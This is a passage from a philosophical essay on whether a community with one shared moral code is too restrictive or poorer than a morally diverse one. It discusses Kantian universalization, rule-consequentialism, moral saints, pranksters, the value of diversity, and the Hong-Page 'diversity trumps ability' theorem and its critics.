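Defenders of Kant reply that these are not complete maxims. Hardly anyone intends to become a doctor whatever the circumstances. A realistic maxim would be to earn a living from medicine if one is suited to it and the community needs more doctors. If everyone followed this maxim, some people would become doctors and the rest would do something else. The conditions are still needed on the practical contradiction reading, because nobody could earn a living from medicine in a world full of doctors.

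However, adding conditions to a maxim can also help cheats. A borrower could limit his maxim to people with his name who borrow on today's date, and a single false promise would not end lending. *Formulating Maxims*, which works through examples from the Kant scholar Allen Wood, proposes a rule that maxims must not contain names, dates or times. This would also help the tennis player, whose maxim would become something like playing when the court is free. But it would not stop a borrower who described himself in general terms that happened to fit nobody else.

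Honest people can also describe the same act differently because, as Gaus argues, they sort the world into different categories. If one resident classes the furnace as an experiment and another as a hazard, they will test different maxims and may get different answers.

The test seems to forbid only some of what the town's rules forbid. The doctor's comforting lie probably fails, because if doctors always told frightened patients that they would recover, and patients knew this, the words would comfort nobody. The clerk's disclosure has a better chance of passing. If clerks always revealed secrets that hid a fraud, fraudsters would confide in them less, but a clerk who wanted less fraud could accept that. The builder's maxim might be to try a new furnace when the danger is slight and the likely benefit to the town is large. If everyone did this, there would be more explosions, but heating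 would improve, and a reasonable person could want to live in such a society. So a code can apply to everyone and still forbid less than the town's code does.

### How many people want to do it

Levine, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2020), in *The logic of universalization guides moral judgment*, deal with the occupation objection differently. They suggest that when people ask "What if everyone did that?", they are imagining a world in which everyone feels free to do it. Everyone already feels free to become a dentist, and society survives because most people don't want to. The answer therefore depends on how many people would do it if they thought it was permissible.

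The researchers tested this with cases in which an act is harmless if a few people do it but harms everybody if many do. In one story, twenty people on holiday fish in a lake, and a new hook would let each of them catch far more. If fewer than three use it, nothing bad happens, but if more than seven do, the fish population collapses. John wants to use the hook and knows that nobody else will. In one version, nobody else is interested. In the other, everybody else would like to use it but holds back out of worry about the fish. Across this story and four similar ones, with 608 participants, 76 per cent found the act acceptable when nobody else was interested, and 44 per cent when everybody else was.

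John's act has the same consequences in both versions, so the harm he does can't explain the difference. Unfairness might explain it, since in one version he benefits from other people's sacrifice, but a further experiment with 250 participants makes this less likely. In that experiment, the others refused the hook out of loyalty to traditional fishing and did not know that it could endanger the fish. John's act was accepted by 51 per cent of participants when more than five users would have destroyed the stock, compared with 93 per cent when no number of users would have harmed it.

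Most people may not reason this way. When Levine and colleagues asked the same participants about several numbers of interested people, 55 per cent accepted John's act every time and 18 per cent rejected it every time. The other 27 per cent changed their answers, mostly at about the number where harm would begin. Picturing the imagined world is also hard. *How do People Universalize?* gives the example of a queue that people have stopped respecting, where everyone's plans depend on everyone else's. It compares models of how people might picture such a world with limited mental effort.

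If the reasoning is sound, people with more varied wishes can permit one another more. Imagine 20 residents and four pastimes, where the local land can support up to five people in each pastime. If all 20 want to hunt, they will ruin the hunting unless a rule stops most of them. If five want each pastime, they can all do as they like without a rule. A town that raises everyone to admire the same way of life may therefore need more restrictions to deal with the crowding, whereas the complaint about the town was that its restrictions caused uniformity.

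Variety has this effect only when the harm depends on how many people do the same thing. One robber harms his victim even if nobody else wants to rob anyone. Where numbers do matter, a quota or a lottery would often restrict people less than a ban.

### The price of an exception

Exceptions can also make a firm rule less restrictive, and people seem to manage them well in daily life. In *When Is It Acceptable to Break the Rules?*, Awad, Levine and colleagues (2022) asked people about cutting in line in 25 scenarios set in a deli, an airport and a bathroom queue, and kept the answers of 301 participants. The researchers note that a customer can usually go straight to the counter for a glass of tap water but not for a soda, even if both would delay the queue equally. They propose that people work out such exceptions by considering the harms and benefits, and what would happen if everyone could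 do the same.

The town's exceptions would be harder to manage, because few people can check whether a doctor lied out of kindness or to hide a mistake, whereas everyone in a deli can see what the customer wants. The philosopher Brad Hooker's rule-consequentialism takes such problems into account. In *Ideal Code, Real World* (2000), he argues that an act is wrong if it breaks the ideal code. This is the code that would have the best expected consequences if the overwhelming majority of people everywhere, in each new generation, accepted it. He sets this majority at 90 per cent for the calculation, and he measures consequences by well-being, with some extra weight for the worst off.

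Hooker counts the difficulty of getting people to accept a moral code among the code's consequences. Longer, more complicated and more demanding codes take more effort to teach, and more people fail to learn them. The best code will therefore be fairly short, and it will sometimes forbid an act that would have done good.

Suppose that an exception for comforting lies would do 50 units of good a year if doctors used it only as intended. The burden of teaching it offsets 20 of those units, and doctors who misjudge or abuse it do 40 units of harm. The exception then produces a net loss of 10 units a year, so the ban on lying is not over-restrictive, even though it prevents some lies that are kind and harmless. If the misuse did only 20 units of harm, the exception would produce a net gain of 10, and the ban would be over-restrictive. A single case in which a lie would have helped therefore doesn't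 show whether the ban is over-restrictive.

Hooker's code is less firm than the town's because it includes a duty to prevent disasters that can override other rules. It would not require the clerk to stay silent about a fraud that was about to ruin everybody.

It is, however, one code for all of humanity. Richard Brandt, an earlier rule-utilitarian, judged right and wrong by the best code for the agent's own society. A single code saves people from working out whose rules govern their dealings with strangers, and it prevents a society from justifying its conduct by rules that benefit its members at outsiders' expense. But a fishing village and a desert town have different problems. A single code can include conditions, such as a rule against wasting whatever is scarce locally, but each condition makes the code harder to teach.

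A society may also benefit from variety. A town might do best with some very cautious residents and some bold ones, and it won't get that mixture by teaching everyone the same degree of caution. Hooker's theory can allow for this if the code leaves people free to choose. But in his calculation, he treats the 10 per cent who do not accept the code mainly as people everyone else has to cope with. The philosopher Michael Ridge objected in 2006 that any fixed percentage is arbitrary, and proposed averaging a code's results over every level of acceptance from none to all.

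Both versions depend on estimates of what a rule would do. For conduct that nobody has tried, there may be very little to base an estimate on.

### A hundred untried practices

In an invented example, a town could try 100 new practices but can't tell in advance which are good. Ten are harmful, and each does 30 units of damage before the residents notice and stop it. Ten are useful, and each yields 10 units of benefit a year from then on. The other 80 make no difference. If the town tries everything at once, it loses 300 units and then gains 100 a year, so it recovers its losses in three years. After ten years it is 700 units ahead of a town that banned everything new.

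Now suppose that one of the harmful practices does 10,000 units of irreversible damage. The other nine still do 270 units of damage in total, so the town loses 10,270 units and needs about 103 years to recover them. The residents may at least be able to recognise 20 practices whose effects would be hard to undo. Say these include the irreversibly harmful practice, one of the other harmful ones and two of the useful ones. The town could ban the 20 and try the rest.

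| Policy | Initial loss | Gain per year | Years to recover the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Try all 100, with every harm reversible | 300 | 100 | 3 |
| Try all 100, with one irreversible harm | 10,270 | 100 | about 103 |
| Ban the 20 that would be hard to undo and try 80 | 240 | 80 | 3 |

The narrow ban gives up 20 units a year and avoids a loss of 10,030, so the missed gains would take about 500 years to exceed the avoided loss. A ban on all 100 practices would give up 100 units a year, and most of that sacrifice would add no safety.

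These results depend on assumptions that people could dispute. If the town discounts future benefits by 1 per cent a year, a gain of 100 every year for ever is worth only 10,000 today, and trying everything never makes up for the irreversible harm. If the harm destroys the town, nobody is left to enjoy the gains, and a recovery time makes no sense. But if there is only a 1 per cent chance that one of the ten harms is the irreversible one, the expected loss is about 400 units, which the town would recover in four years. Some residents would accept that gamble. Others would refuse it because a low average loss would not help their town if the irreversible harm occurred.

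Firm bans are easiest to justify when they prevent severe harm that is hard to reverse and are narrow enough to leave most useful practices alone. They also make sense where people would often misjudge or abuse an exception, as Hooker's reasoning implies, or where harm spreads before anyone can notice it. The case for a ban is much weaker when the damage is small, visible and easy to stop. Gaus and Nichols argue that codes based on natural liberty have a great advantage in open societies because they are well suited to exploring new circumstances. The example supports this claim for the 80 practices that the town can safely abandon, but not for the irreversible one.

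A town is more likely to discover that it wrongly allowed one of these practices than that it wrongly banned one. People hurt by a harmful practice complain, but when the town bans a useful one, it loses 10 units a year that nobody has ever had, and residents cannot tell that practice from the 80 that would have made no difference. They may even cite the lack of any known benefit as a reason to keep the ban.

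Such mistakes can accumulate. Suppose all ten useful practices are in use, and each decade a false alarm leads the town to ban a tenth of those that remain. If the town never reviews its bans, it can expect to have about six left after 50 years. It would have corrected most of its mistaken permissions in the same period, so its code would have become steadily more restrictive without anyone intending it.

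A well-founded ban can also remove the evidence that it is needed. If a ban on a dangerous furnace prevents every explosion, people may decide after a few generations that their ancestors were too cautious. The absence of accidents doesn't show whether the ban is wise or pointless, so residents need evidence from somewhere it doesn't apply, such as a limited trial or a neighbouring town with different rules. Mill hoped that "experiments in living" would supply such evidence. Sometimes it comes from a resident who breaks the rule and gets caught, but this can't happen in a town where everyone obeys.

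## Whether a community of equally upright people is the best one

Suppose a town's rules are all correct, forbidding nothing they ought to allow, and every resident follows them out of conviction. Most of the complaint about uniformity then no longer applies, because there are no bad rules that someone needs to break or object to. Some philosophers think the town would still lack something, although they disagree about whether what it lacks is moral.

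### What moral saints leave out

The philosopher Susan Wolf is glad that neither she nor the people she cares about most are moral saints. In *Moral Saints*, Wolf (1982) uses the term for someone whose every action is as morally good as possible, which she thinks requires a life devoted above all to other people's welfare. She describes a Loving Saint, who finds happiness in the happiness of others and gives gladly, and a Rational Saint, who wants what most people want but gives it up out of duty.

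Both would miss a great deal. Someone who spends every hour healing the sick or raising money for Oxfam has no time to read Victorian novels, play the oboe or improve a backhand. Other good qualities conflict with sainthood even when there is time for them. Sarcastic wit requires some resignation to people's faults, whereas a saint ought to look for the best in everybody. Elaborate cooking uses resources that could do more good elsewhere. Wolf expects saints to be very, very nice and worries that this would make them dull.

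Wolf distinguishes the desire to be as good as possible from other consuming ambitions, such as an Olympic swimmer's, which also leave little room for other interests but aren't usually criticized for it. The swimmer's ambition is merely stronger than her other desires, while a moral saint gives the desire to be good authority over all the others. If the Loving Saint can cancel a fishing trip without regret, Wolf doubts that he ever loved fishing. The Rational Saint may love it, but she suspects him of self-hatred or a pathological fear of damnation.

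She also thinks that a world in which many people became saints, or even tried to, would probably contain less happiness than one in which people pursued a variety of ideals. But she admits that this doesn't excuse an individual utilitarian from trying to become a saint, because the happiness a person now gains from a well-rounded life is tiny compared with the good they could do for the starving and the homeless. These two claims are compatible if saints become less useful as their number grows. The first thousand people to devote themselves to famine relief might save many lives, while the last thousand in a world of saints would find little famine left to relieve. So Wolf's argument gives little reason to want fewer saints than there are now, even though it is a reason not to want everyone to be one.

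Adams (1984), in *Saints*, replies that real saints are nothing like this. Francis of Assisi was eccentric, Gandhi offended many people, and hardly anyone found either of them boring. Adams thinks Wolf wrongly assumes that a perfectly good person must make every act as good as possible. A person can be as morally worthy as anyone could be and still take a nap when she might have examined her conscience. Few people would call Albert Schweitzer less of a saint for keeping a piano during his humanitarian work in Africa and playing it even before he realised that this would help him raise money.

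Adams agrees that not everyone should be like Gandhi, who could hardly have also become a world-class violinist. But he thinks there may be other ways of being a saint. He understands sainthood as sharing in God's interests, and a God who created every human capacity may care about painting and music for their own sake. Bach could therefore have been a saint, but a saint could not have painted most of what Edvard Munch did. Adams admires Munch's pictures but would not wish the unhappiness in them on anyone he cared about.

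In this reply, Adams concedes to Wolf that morality, if it concerns only the good of other people, is too narrow to deserve anyone's complete devotion. His saints can differ because they are devoted to something wider, but that doesn't help readers who don't believe in God. Wolf rejects the alternative of widening morality itself so that creativity and style become moral virtues. It seems wrong to blame people for lacking taste, and we hope people will do some of the best things in life for reasons other than moral ones, as when a father is kind to his son.

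A person can keep a code without being a saint. The town's five rules are all prohibitions, and a resident could obey them all without giving any money to Oxfam. Wolf says that, on one reading of Kant, morality is a limited set of obligations that a person could fulfil without losing their whole personality. She dislikes that reading because it denies that doing more than morality requires is morally better. But a town can avoid that objection by admiring great sacrifices without demanding them. Her argument counts against a community that expects everyone to do as much good as they can, but not against one that only expects people to be honest.

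### Pranksters among the saints

In *Prankster's Ethics*, Egan and Weatherson (2004) claim that a few minor offenders, though not murderers, would improve a society of equally upright people. They count differences in moral behaviour as moral diversity, so a morally diverse society, in their sense, contains some people who do wrong. Their claim would apply to the honest town too.

One of their examples is Sam, who throws pies at ordinary people for fun. The argument runs as follows:

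1. A community of moral saints would be better if it also contained a few mostly harmless pranksters.
2. Those pranksters would be acting wrongly.
3. If acting rightly just meant making the world better, pranksters who made the world better would be acting rightly.
4. So acting rightly does not just mean making the world better.

Egan and Weatherson support the first premise by pointing out that saints have had no reason to protect themselves. Sam's pies would prompt them to take simple precautions, which would also help if somebody worse arrived. If the pranks are harmless enough, some people will mistakenly think they are morally acceptable, and others can enjoy arguing with them. In another example, a dinner guest makes everyone uncomfortable by using an offensive word, but the others get a story to tell at later parties and a reason to reconsider their standards.

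Egan and Weatherson ask which society a person would choose without knowing their position in it, rather than adding up these benefits. They say they would choose the one with an occasional pie-thrower, even at the risk of a pie in the face, but not one in which doctors kill healthy patients for their organs. This difference matters because some consequentialists, who judge acts by their results, deny that the murderous doctor makes the world better, but they can't say the same about Sam.

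The second premise assumes that it is wrong to hurt people for one's own amusement. If both premises are true, it is not always better for everyone to do what is right. Egan and Weatherson add that it is not always better for everyone to have a good character, because the guest is valuable only if his rudeness is spontaneous, and a good person who swore at dinner as a public service would just be tiresome.

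The claim that a community needs wrongdoers is less plausible for precautions than for entertainment. A town could pay someone to test its locks, with the owners' consent, and learn as much as it would from a burglar. The benefits that do need a wrongdoer are mostly amusement and the occasional rethinking of manners, and these are small.

A consequentialist will say that if Sam's pies improve the town, Sam does nothing wrong. One argument for this is that the residents might agree that somebody ought to start throwing pies, and the first person to do so would then seem to be acting as they ought. Egan and Weatherson reply that "somebody ought to throw pies" is ambiguous. It can mean that it would be good if somebody threw them, which is true even though everyone has a duty not to, or that some person has a duty to throw them, which is false.

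This defeats the short argument, but it doesn't prove that Sam acts wrongly. A consequentialist who judges an act only by whether it makes things better will see no second meaning of "ought". Egan and Weatherson admit that they rely on intuitions, which they find a little puzzling, and that a reader could reject one of them. They also claim that the offensive word does good precisely because it is wrong to say it. But surely the other guests only need to think it wrong, since they would tell the same story afterwards even if they were mistaken.

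A better defence of the second premise compares a single prank with a general permission to play pranks. Suppose each prankster does 10 units of harm a year. The first brings 30 units of benefit, the second 12, the third 5, and any others bring none. The town does best with two pranksters, which leave it 22 units better off than with none. If the town allowed pranks and ten residents played them, it would be 53 units worse off. The ban is therefore not over-restrictive, although the town does best when two people break it. If Egan and Weatherson are right that calculated offences are only annoying, licensing two official pranksters would not help much.

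Under Hooker's rule-consequentialism, the pranks could be wrong for this reason even if a few of them improve the world. The argument would then defeat only the simpler view that an act is right whenever it makes things better. It also gives the town no reason to change its code or to stop blaming Sam. If Durkheim was right that a society of saints would treat trivial faults as crimes, the town would always have some offenders.

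### Different priorities without wrongdoing

People can also differ morally when nobody is doing anything wrong. Amélie Rorty, whose defence of moral diversity Haidt and colleagues tried to answer, was interested in differences of priority. In *The Advantages of Moral Diversity* (1992), she argues that people live better among neighbours whose values differ from their own in everyday habits and actions. Habits affect what people notice. An aggressive person tends to see opposition in what others do, and responds in ways that provoke it. Someone preoccupied with power, even an egalitarian who wants none, will notice who is giving orders when others see only a well-run meeting. If the two serve on the same committee, each can correct the other.

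People who differ morally can fight each other. Rorty accepts that unchecked diversity leads to chaos, and that a community needs general principles to prevent it. But she does not think people must agree on how to interpret these principles or why they should follow them. The principles have to shape habits and institutions well enough for people to cooperate, and some are best left ambiguous. She admits that schools and other institutions that would produce such habits are very hard to design.

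To judge whether a conflict has stayed within bounds, Rorty distinguishes constructive opposition, which leaves all the parties better off by the standards of their original projects, from bullying, which frustrates one party's projects by closing off its options. This test works well for a dispute between a cautious builder and a bold one, who may end up with a better furnace, but badly when one of the projects is unjust. Residents who stopped a master from beating his servants would close off his options and frustrate him, and few people would call them bullies. So the test requires prior agreement about which projects count, and a shared code is one way to provide it.

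*Outline of "Moral Diversity and the Division of Moral Labor"* (Nguyen and Bailey, 2025) takes the idea further. Nguyen, whose own wording the outline uses, warns that the unfinished paper surveys possible arguments without giving a conclusive one. The outline starts with two characters, a "moral warrior" who fights for justice and an empathetic person who is quick to forgive. Most people know someone of each kind and are glad of both.

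Nguyen and Bailey claim that it can be good for people to disagree about the goal itself, which is more radical than the widely accepted idea that people who share a goal can divide up the work. When a student plagiarises, the warrior wants a report and a punishment, and the empathetic teacher wants a conversation and a second chance. They may both want "the human good", but they disagree about what a good outcome would be.

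An obvious alternative is for everyone to be angry when a case calls for anger and forgiving when it calls for forgiveness. Nguyen and Bailey reply that part of being a warrior is not seeing reasons for empathy as important, and part of being very empathetic is not seeing reasons for anger as important. They call this occlusion. A person who could switch at will would not quite have either character. This is plausible as psychology, but it doesn't show that the fixed characters are better than the flexible one. A critic can say that specialists are only a substitute for a wise person, who would notice whatever mattered most in each case.

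Their best reply may be that specialists are easy to find. In graduate school, Nguyen had one adviser who adapted comments to his mood and another who bluntly told him everything that was wrong with a paper, and he could go to whichever he needed. Suppose a flexible adviser reads a student's needs correctly 80 per cent of the time. A student who knows his own needs more often than that does better with two advisers with fixed styles, as long as he has access to both. A student with only one of them may do much worse.

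### One code with different roles

A single code could provide much of this by giving people different duties, as professional ethics already does. Engineers have to report dangers to the public, while lawyers have to keep their clients' secrets, and everybody can endorse both rules. The town could let its clerks keep secrets and appoint auditors to look for fraud. Nguyen and Bailey grant that a spontaneous person can learn to be strict as an ombudsman, and that people who want strictness will then know where to find it. They think it is better for the difference to come from temperament in less formal settings, but the outline gives no reason.

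Roles can change what people notice. Rorty remarks that urban policemen tend to become alert to signs of crime whatever they were like before, and that even indifferent teachers learn to recognize boredom in a face. If so, a community could train people with the same principles to notice different things, and might get much of the benefit of pooling their judgments.

Roles are also fairer. If half the teachers at a school report plagiarism and half forgive it, and two students are each caught by a teacher at random, there is a 50 per cent chance that one will be punished and the other let off for the same offence. Nguyen and Bailey suspect that the demand for consistency comes from bureaucratic institutions, an idea they take from the historian Lorraine Daston. Even if it does, the punished student still has good reason to complain. The school could instead assign a tutor to argue for mercy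 and an examiner to argue for a penalty in every case, and then decide all the cases by the same standard.

Still, a code can't assign people to be one another's forgiving friends. Its officials also get their duties from the code, so they may disagree about a case without anyone doubting the code itself. The town could appoint an official critic, but someone who objects because it is his job may not be convincing. The lack of convincing criticism matters a great deal if the residents are wrong to believe the code is correct, and little otherwise.

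### Whether diversity is good in itself

These arguments value moral differences for their effects. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel thinks such differences are also good for their own sake. In *The Intrinsic Value of Diversity* (2026), he discusses a draft of Nguyen and Bailey's paper and then asks the reader to imagine a distant planet that nobody on Earth will ever see. Most people would hope that it had life, that the life included more than microbes, and that some of it could make art and tell jokes. Schwitzgebel expects them also to hope that its inhabitants differed in their values and opinions, including ethical ones. He describes this as a vivid statement of something he hopes the reader already accepts, not an argument.

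A commenter on the essay objected that moral correctness should come first. If there is a right answer about whether to divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of several, it is odd to hope that some people get it wrong. Schwitzgebel gives two reasons for not making ethics an exception. Many moral questions have no single best answer, and ethical values blend into the other values of, say, a farmer or an athlete. These reasons support variety where several answers are acceptable, but they don't give the upright town a reason to want a resident who thinks fraud is harmless. People who share Schwitzgebel's hope for the planet may be picturing its conversations and art more than its moral errors.

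Livermore (2024), in *Valuing Diversity*, uses a thought experiment to isolate the value of variety more carefully. A society plans to settle distant stars with ships that each support about a million people. It can build many more ships if they all carry copies of the same million embryos than if each carries different embryos. The copied colonies would stay very similar indefinitely. Livermore stipulates that copying produces more total well-being, even allowing for the risk that identical colonies all fail in the same way, and that the colonists don't mind being copies. Anyone who still thinks the smaller number of varied colonies is better in some way values variety apart from its effects on well-being.

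Livermore's view, which he calls heteric welfarism (from the Greek for "different"), is that a world with more varied experiences is better, other things being equal. In the version he finds most plausible, only good experiences count, since otherwise a new kind of agony could improve the world. The view still has awkward results. On this view, a world can be worse even though one person is better off and nobody is worse off, if the improvement makes lives more alike. The view also gives a reason to save members of a rare culture before an equal number of people from a large, uniform one, though Livermore allows that the principle of equal respect might override that reason.

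He suggests measuring variety with an index devised by the economist Martin Weitzman. One starts with any life, finds the life most similar to it, and notes the distance between them. One then finds the life closest to either of those, and so on, and adds up the distances. Nobody knows how to measure the distance between two lives precisely, but an invented example shows how the index applies to the town. A farmer, a musician and a doctor share a moral code but lead different lives, each 10 units from the other two, while three farmers disagree about ethics but live only 2 units apart. The first group has a variety of 20 and the second has a variety of 4.

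So a morally uniform town could do very well by Livermore's standard. On his view, the town has a reason to avoid rules that close off enjoyable ways of living, as the rule about risk does for inventors. It has much less reason to want disagreement about whether lying is wrong, unless that disagreement leads people to live differently.

Other philosophers doubt that variety matters in itself. Mosquera (2015), in *The harm they inflict when values conflict*, argues that diversity is only a relation between things, and that people who promote it, for example by reintroducing predators, can cause a great deal of suffering. Baum and Owe (2024), in *On the Intrinsic Value of Diversity*, think diversity can have value in itself even though it is a relation, because a group can be diverse in itself much as a person can be tall. But they also discuss prisons, which hold far fewer women than men.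 Locking up more women would make prisons more diverse, but hardly anyone would want that. Baum and Owe conclude that many kinds of diversity are good in themselves, but perhaps only weakly compared with other values. A weak value could settle the choice between two towns that were otherwise equally good, but it could not justify putting up with a serious wrong for the sake of variety.

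## Moral diversity as a way of finding better answers

Defenders of moral diversity often make the stronger claim that people who think differently find better answers together than people who think alike. They take much of their evidence from research on problem-solving, where the claim is precise enough for critics to check.

### Stopping at a local best

People who want to improve something usually start from what they already have and try small changes. Gaus describes a manufacturer who does this with a product. Slight variations are easy to assess, because most of what she knows about the current version still applies, and she can build on any that are better. But she may reach a local optimum, a version that every small change makes worse, even though a very different one would be far better. A team at Sony could have perfected the Betamax video recorder this way without getting any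 closer to the laser disc.

Whether a change seems small depends on how people sort the possibilities. Gaus imagines two teams, here called Red and Blue, considering the same five designs. Red arranges them by similarity as 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, and Blue arranges them as 1, 2, 5, 4, 3. Gaus gives no scores, but suppose designs 1 to 5 are worth 50, 60, 45, 40 and 90. Both teams start with design 1 and find that design 2 is better. Red then tries design 3, which is worse, and design 4, which is worse still, so it stops at design 2. Blue tries design 5 next because it sees it as a small variation on design 2, and finds that it is worth 50% more. If Red values the same qualities, it can adopt Blue's discovery.

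Red would also have found design 5 if it had tried one more design, so continuing the search would have worked as well as adding a second team. Blue's success also doesn't show that it understood anything Red had missed. Blue would have found design 5 two times out of three even if it had tried the last three designs in random order and given up after two failures.

Patience helps less when there are too many possibilities to try, and Gaus thinks there are too many in the case of justice. Replying to critics of his book *The Tyranny of the Ideal*, he imagines a society that can run public goods, private goods, incomes and jobs each by market, bureaucracy or democratic vote. That gives 3⁴, or 81, possible societies, and with ten things to run there would be 59,049.

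A democratic socialist gives her present society, where officials provide public goods and markets do the rest, 50 out of 100 for justice. In her ideal society, the market supplies private goods and people vote on everything else. Voting on public goods would bring society closer to that ideal, but it might lower the score to 40, because the rich would still be rich and could control the vote. Letting officials set incomes might raise the score to 60, but she thinks it leads away from the ideal. She has to choose between a more just society now and one that looks more like her goal. Someone who saw official control of incomes as a step toward the same ideal would not face that choice.

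### The ring experiment

Hong and Page (2004), in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers*, argue that "diversity trumps ability" under certain conditions. Suppose an organisation has tested 1,000 applicants on a hard problem and wants to hire 20. Hong and Page argue that, under those conditions, it will do better to choose 20 at random than to take the top 20 scorers.

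They tested this with a computer simulation in which 2,000 possible solutions form a ring, each with a random value between 0 and 100. Each problem solver searches the ring using three different numbers from 1 to 12 in a fixed order, which are the distances it can look ahead. There are 12 × 11 × 10 = 1,320 such rules. For example, on a smaller ring of 200 points, a solver with the rule 1, 4, 11 that starts at point 194 looks first at point 195. If that is no better, it looks at 198. If 198 is better, it moves there and looks 11 places further on, which takes it past 200 to point 9. It stops when none of its three steps leads to a better point. Its score is the average value of the points where it stops, over every starting point.

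The solvers in a group take turns. Each searches until it gets stuck, and the next continues from there, until none of them can improve on the current point. Hong and Page compared groups of the solvers that scored highest individually with randomly picked groups of the same size. The table gives the average group scores over 50 trials.

| Group size and longest possible step | Best performers | Random solvers |
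|---|---|---|
| 10 solvers, steps up to 12 | 92.56 | 94.53 |
| 20 solvers, steps up to 12 | 93.78 | 94.72 |
| 10 solvers, steps up to 20 | 93.52 | 96.08 |

In one typical run, the ten best solvers averaged 87.1 on their own and reached 93.2 together, while the random ten averaged 85.6 on their own and reached 94.7 together. The random group gained 9.1 and the best group only 6.1, because the best performers had similar rules and so tended to get stuck in the same places. In *Making the Difference*, Page distinguishes this benefit from that of a varied set of investments, which only spreads risk, whereas problem-solving tools can achieve more in combination than separately.

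The size of the random group's lead also depends on how similar the solvers are in ability. In that run, only 3 points separated the best of the 1,320 solvers from the worst, so an organisation lost very little by ignoring the scores. Most employers would lose more, because their applicants differ more in ability.

### What the theorem proves

Hong and Page also proved a theorem to explain the result. It has these conditions:

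- All the solvers value the solutions in the same way, and one solution is better than all the others.
- A solver never moves to a worse solution, and it gains nothing by searching again from where it stopped.
- No solver reaches the best solution from every starting point.
- At every solution except the best, at least one solver can make an improvement.
- One solver has a higher average score than any other.

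Suppose someone draws solvers at random from such a population, with repeats allowed. According to the theorem, with probability one, there are two numbers, N₁ and a larger N, such that N₁ randomly drawn solvers do better together than the best N₁ from a separate random draw of N.

*Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (Romaniega, 2023) gives a small example of how the conditions work. Three solvers look for the best of four solutions, and the table shows where each one stops. The values are out of 100, and the names are added here.

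| Starting solution and its value | Ann | Ben | Cora |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (25) | B | A | B |
| B (50) | B | C | B |
| C (75) | D | C | C |
| D (100) | D | D | D |
| Average value reached | 75 | 68.75 | 68.75 |

Ann is the best solver, but she can't get past B, and neither could a thousand copies of her. Ben can move from B to C, and Ann can then move from C to D, so the three of them together reach D from any starting point.

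The mathematician Abigail Thompson, in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014), uses a die to explain why the theorem then follows almost automatically. Let each face stand for one of six solvers. Fifty rolls will almost certainly include all six, since the chance of missing a face is less than 1 in 1,000. After 10,000 rolls, the best 50 will almost certainly be 50 copies of the best solver. The theorem therefore compares all the solvers with the best one alone, and its conditions guarantee that the full group always succeeds and the single solver sometimes fails. Thompson calls this trivial, and points out that nobody can hire 50 people from six applicants.

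She also found that the theorem was false as Hong and Page stated it. If B and C had the same value, one solver might move from B to C and another from C back to B. Neither solution would stop everybody, but the group would never make progress. To rule this out, the theorem needs the further condition that no two solutions are equally good.

Romaniega agrees that the theorem is trivial and argues that its conditions imply things nobody would believe about a real committee. Under those conditions, a large enough random group always includes the best solver and always agrees unanimously on the right answer. Extra copies of a good solver add nothing, so 100 copies of the mathematician Terence Tao would get no further with a hard problem than one. The political philosopher Hélène Landemore, who bases an argument for democracy on the theorem, finds it amazing that a random group can do better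 than a "bunch of Einsteins". Romaniega replies that Hong and Page assumed that many Einsteins are no better than one. Hong and Page acknowledge that their best performers are identical only because they simplified the problem to a finite set of solutions, and say that in a more general version the best performers are only similar.

Romaniega goes too far, however, when he uses the example of the three solvers to show that a group can't outperform Ann unless it includes her. Ben and Cora together end at C if they start at A, B or C, and stay at D if they start there, so they average 81.25, while Ann averages 75. Two weaker solvers can therefore beat the best one, or any number of copies of her, if they get stuck in different places. That much of the slogan is true, though the theorem doesn't show how often this happens.

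### Randomness and expertise

The theorem does not explain the simulation either. Thompson notes that a solver at the second-best point on the ring can improve only by moving to the best point, which must be within reach ahead of it. With 2,000 points and steps of up to 20, the best point will be out of reach about 99 times in 100. No solver can then improve from the second-best point, which breaks one of the theorem's conditions.

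Thompson attributes the random group's success to randomness, which often improves computer algorithms, and not to diversity. She argues that if diversity were the cause, the most diverse groups should do best. She formed groups of ten that were as diverse as possible by Hong and Page's measure, and they did worse than the median of 200 random groups.

That measure is strange, though, because it compares two rules place by place, so it treats 5, 6, 9 and 9, 5, 6 as completely different even though they contain the same steps. *Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities* (Grim, Singer and colleagues, 2019) instead counts how many of the 12 possible steps a group has among its members. On one of the paper's rings, all nine of the best solvers had steps of 4 and 12 in their rules, and together they had only five different steps. Nine random solvers would have about 11 on average.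 Groups that covered as many steps as possible did significantly better than random groups. Daniel Singer, one of the co-authors, developed this reply to Thompson in a separate 2019 article, arguing that diverse groups clearly beat random ones on some measures of diversity. This is a good answer to her claim about randomness, but it doesn't address her complaint that three numbers are a poor model of a person.

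Grim and colleagues also repeated the original experiment with groups of nine on 1,000 rings. The random groups averaged 94.82, the groups of best performers averaged 92.53, and the random group won 97.6 per cent of the time. But they deny that the best performers were experts. An expert on the fuel efficiency of this year's cars should also be good at judging next year's, but a rule that does well on one ring of random values is no more likely than any other to do well on the next.

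So that expertise could help, they made the rings smoother by setting random values at some of the points and joining these with straight lines. When the set points were more than about four places apart on average, the best performers beat the random groups. Success on one ring also helped to predict success on others like it. Nearly all the best rules now included a step of 1, which is good for climbing a slope, and most included a step of 12, which can cross a valley. The best performers' lead was small. When the set points were six places apart on average, they scored 0.760 and the random groups 0.756, on a scale from 0 to 1.

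But the random groups usually won when the longest available step was at least three times the average distance between the set points. They also did better when they were larger, and when all members searched at once from the same point and then moved to the best solution any of them had found. Groups that mixed top performers with random solvers were often better than groups made up of only one kind.

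For Gaus's manufacturer, small changes are a sensible way to search only if similar designs tend to be about equally good. Her problem is therefore more like the smoother rings, where experts can do better, than the original ring, where the values of neighbouring points are unrelated. Gaus also suggests that she fund a few teams to work on radical alternatives. This is comparable to allowing longer steps, which favoured the random groups. No one knows which effect would be greater in a real firm or town. *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving*, which reports another replication, concludes that diversity may sometimes beat ability but that Hong and Page's models can't reliably show when.

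### Averaging different predictions

People also have to predict what their choices will lead to, and Gaus thinks a community does this better if its members use different predictive models. He relies on the diversity prediction theorem, which concerns the average of a set of guesses:

squared error of the average = average squared error − variance of the guesses

The variance is the average squared distance of the guesses from their average. Suppose the true value is 10 and two people guess 6 and 12. Their average is 9, which has a squared error of 1. The guesses have squared errors of 16 and 4, which average 10. Each guess is 3 away from 9, so the variance is 9. The squared error of the average guess (1) therefore equals the average squared error (10) minus the variance (9).

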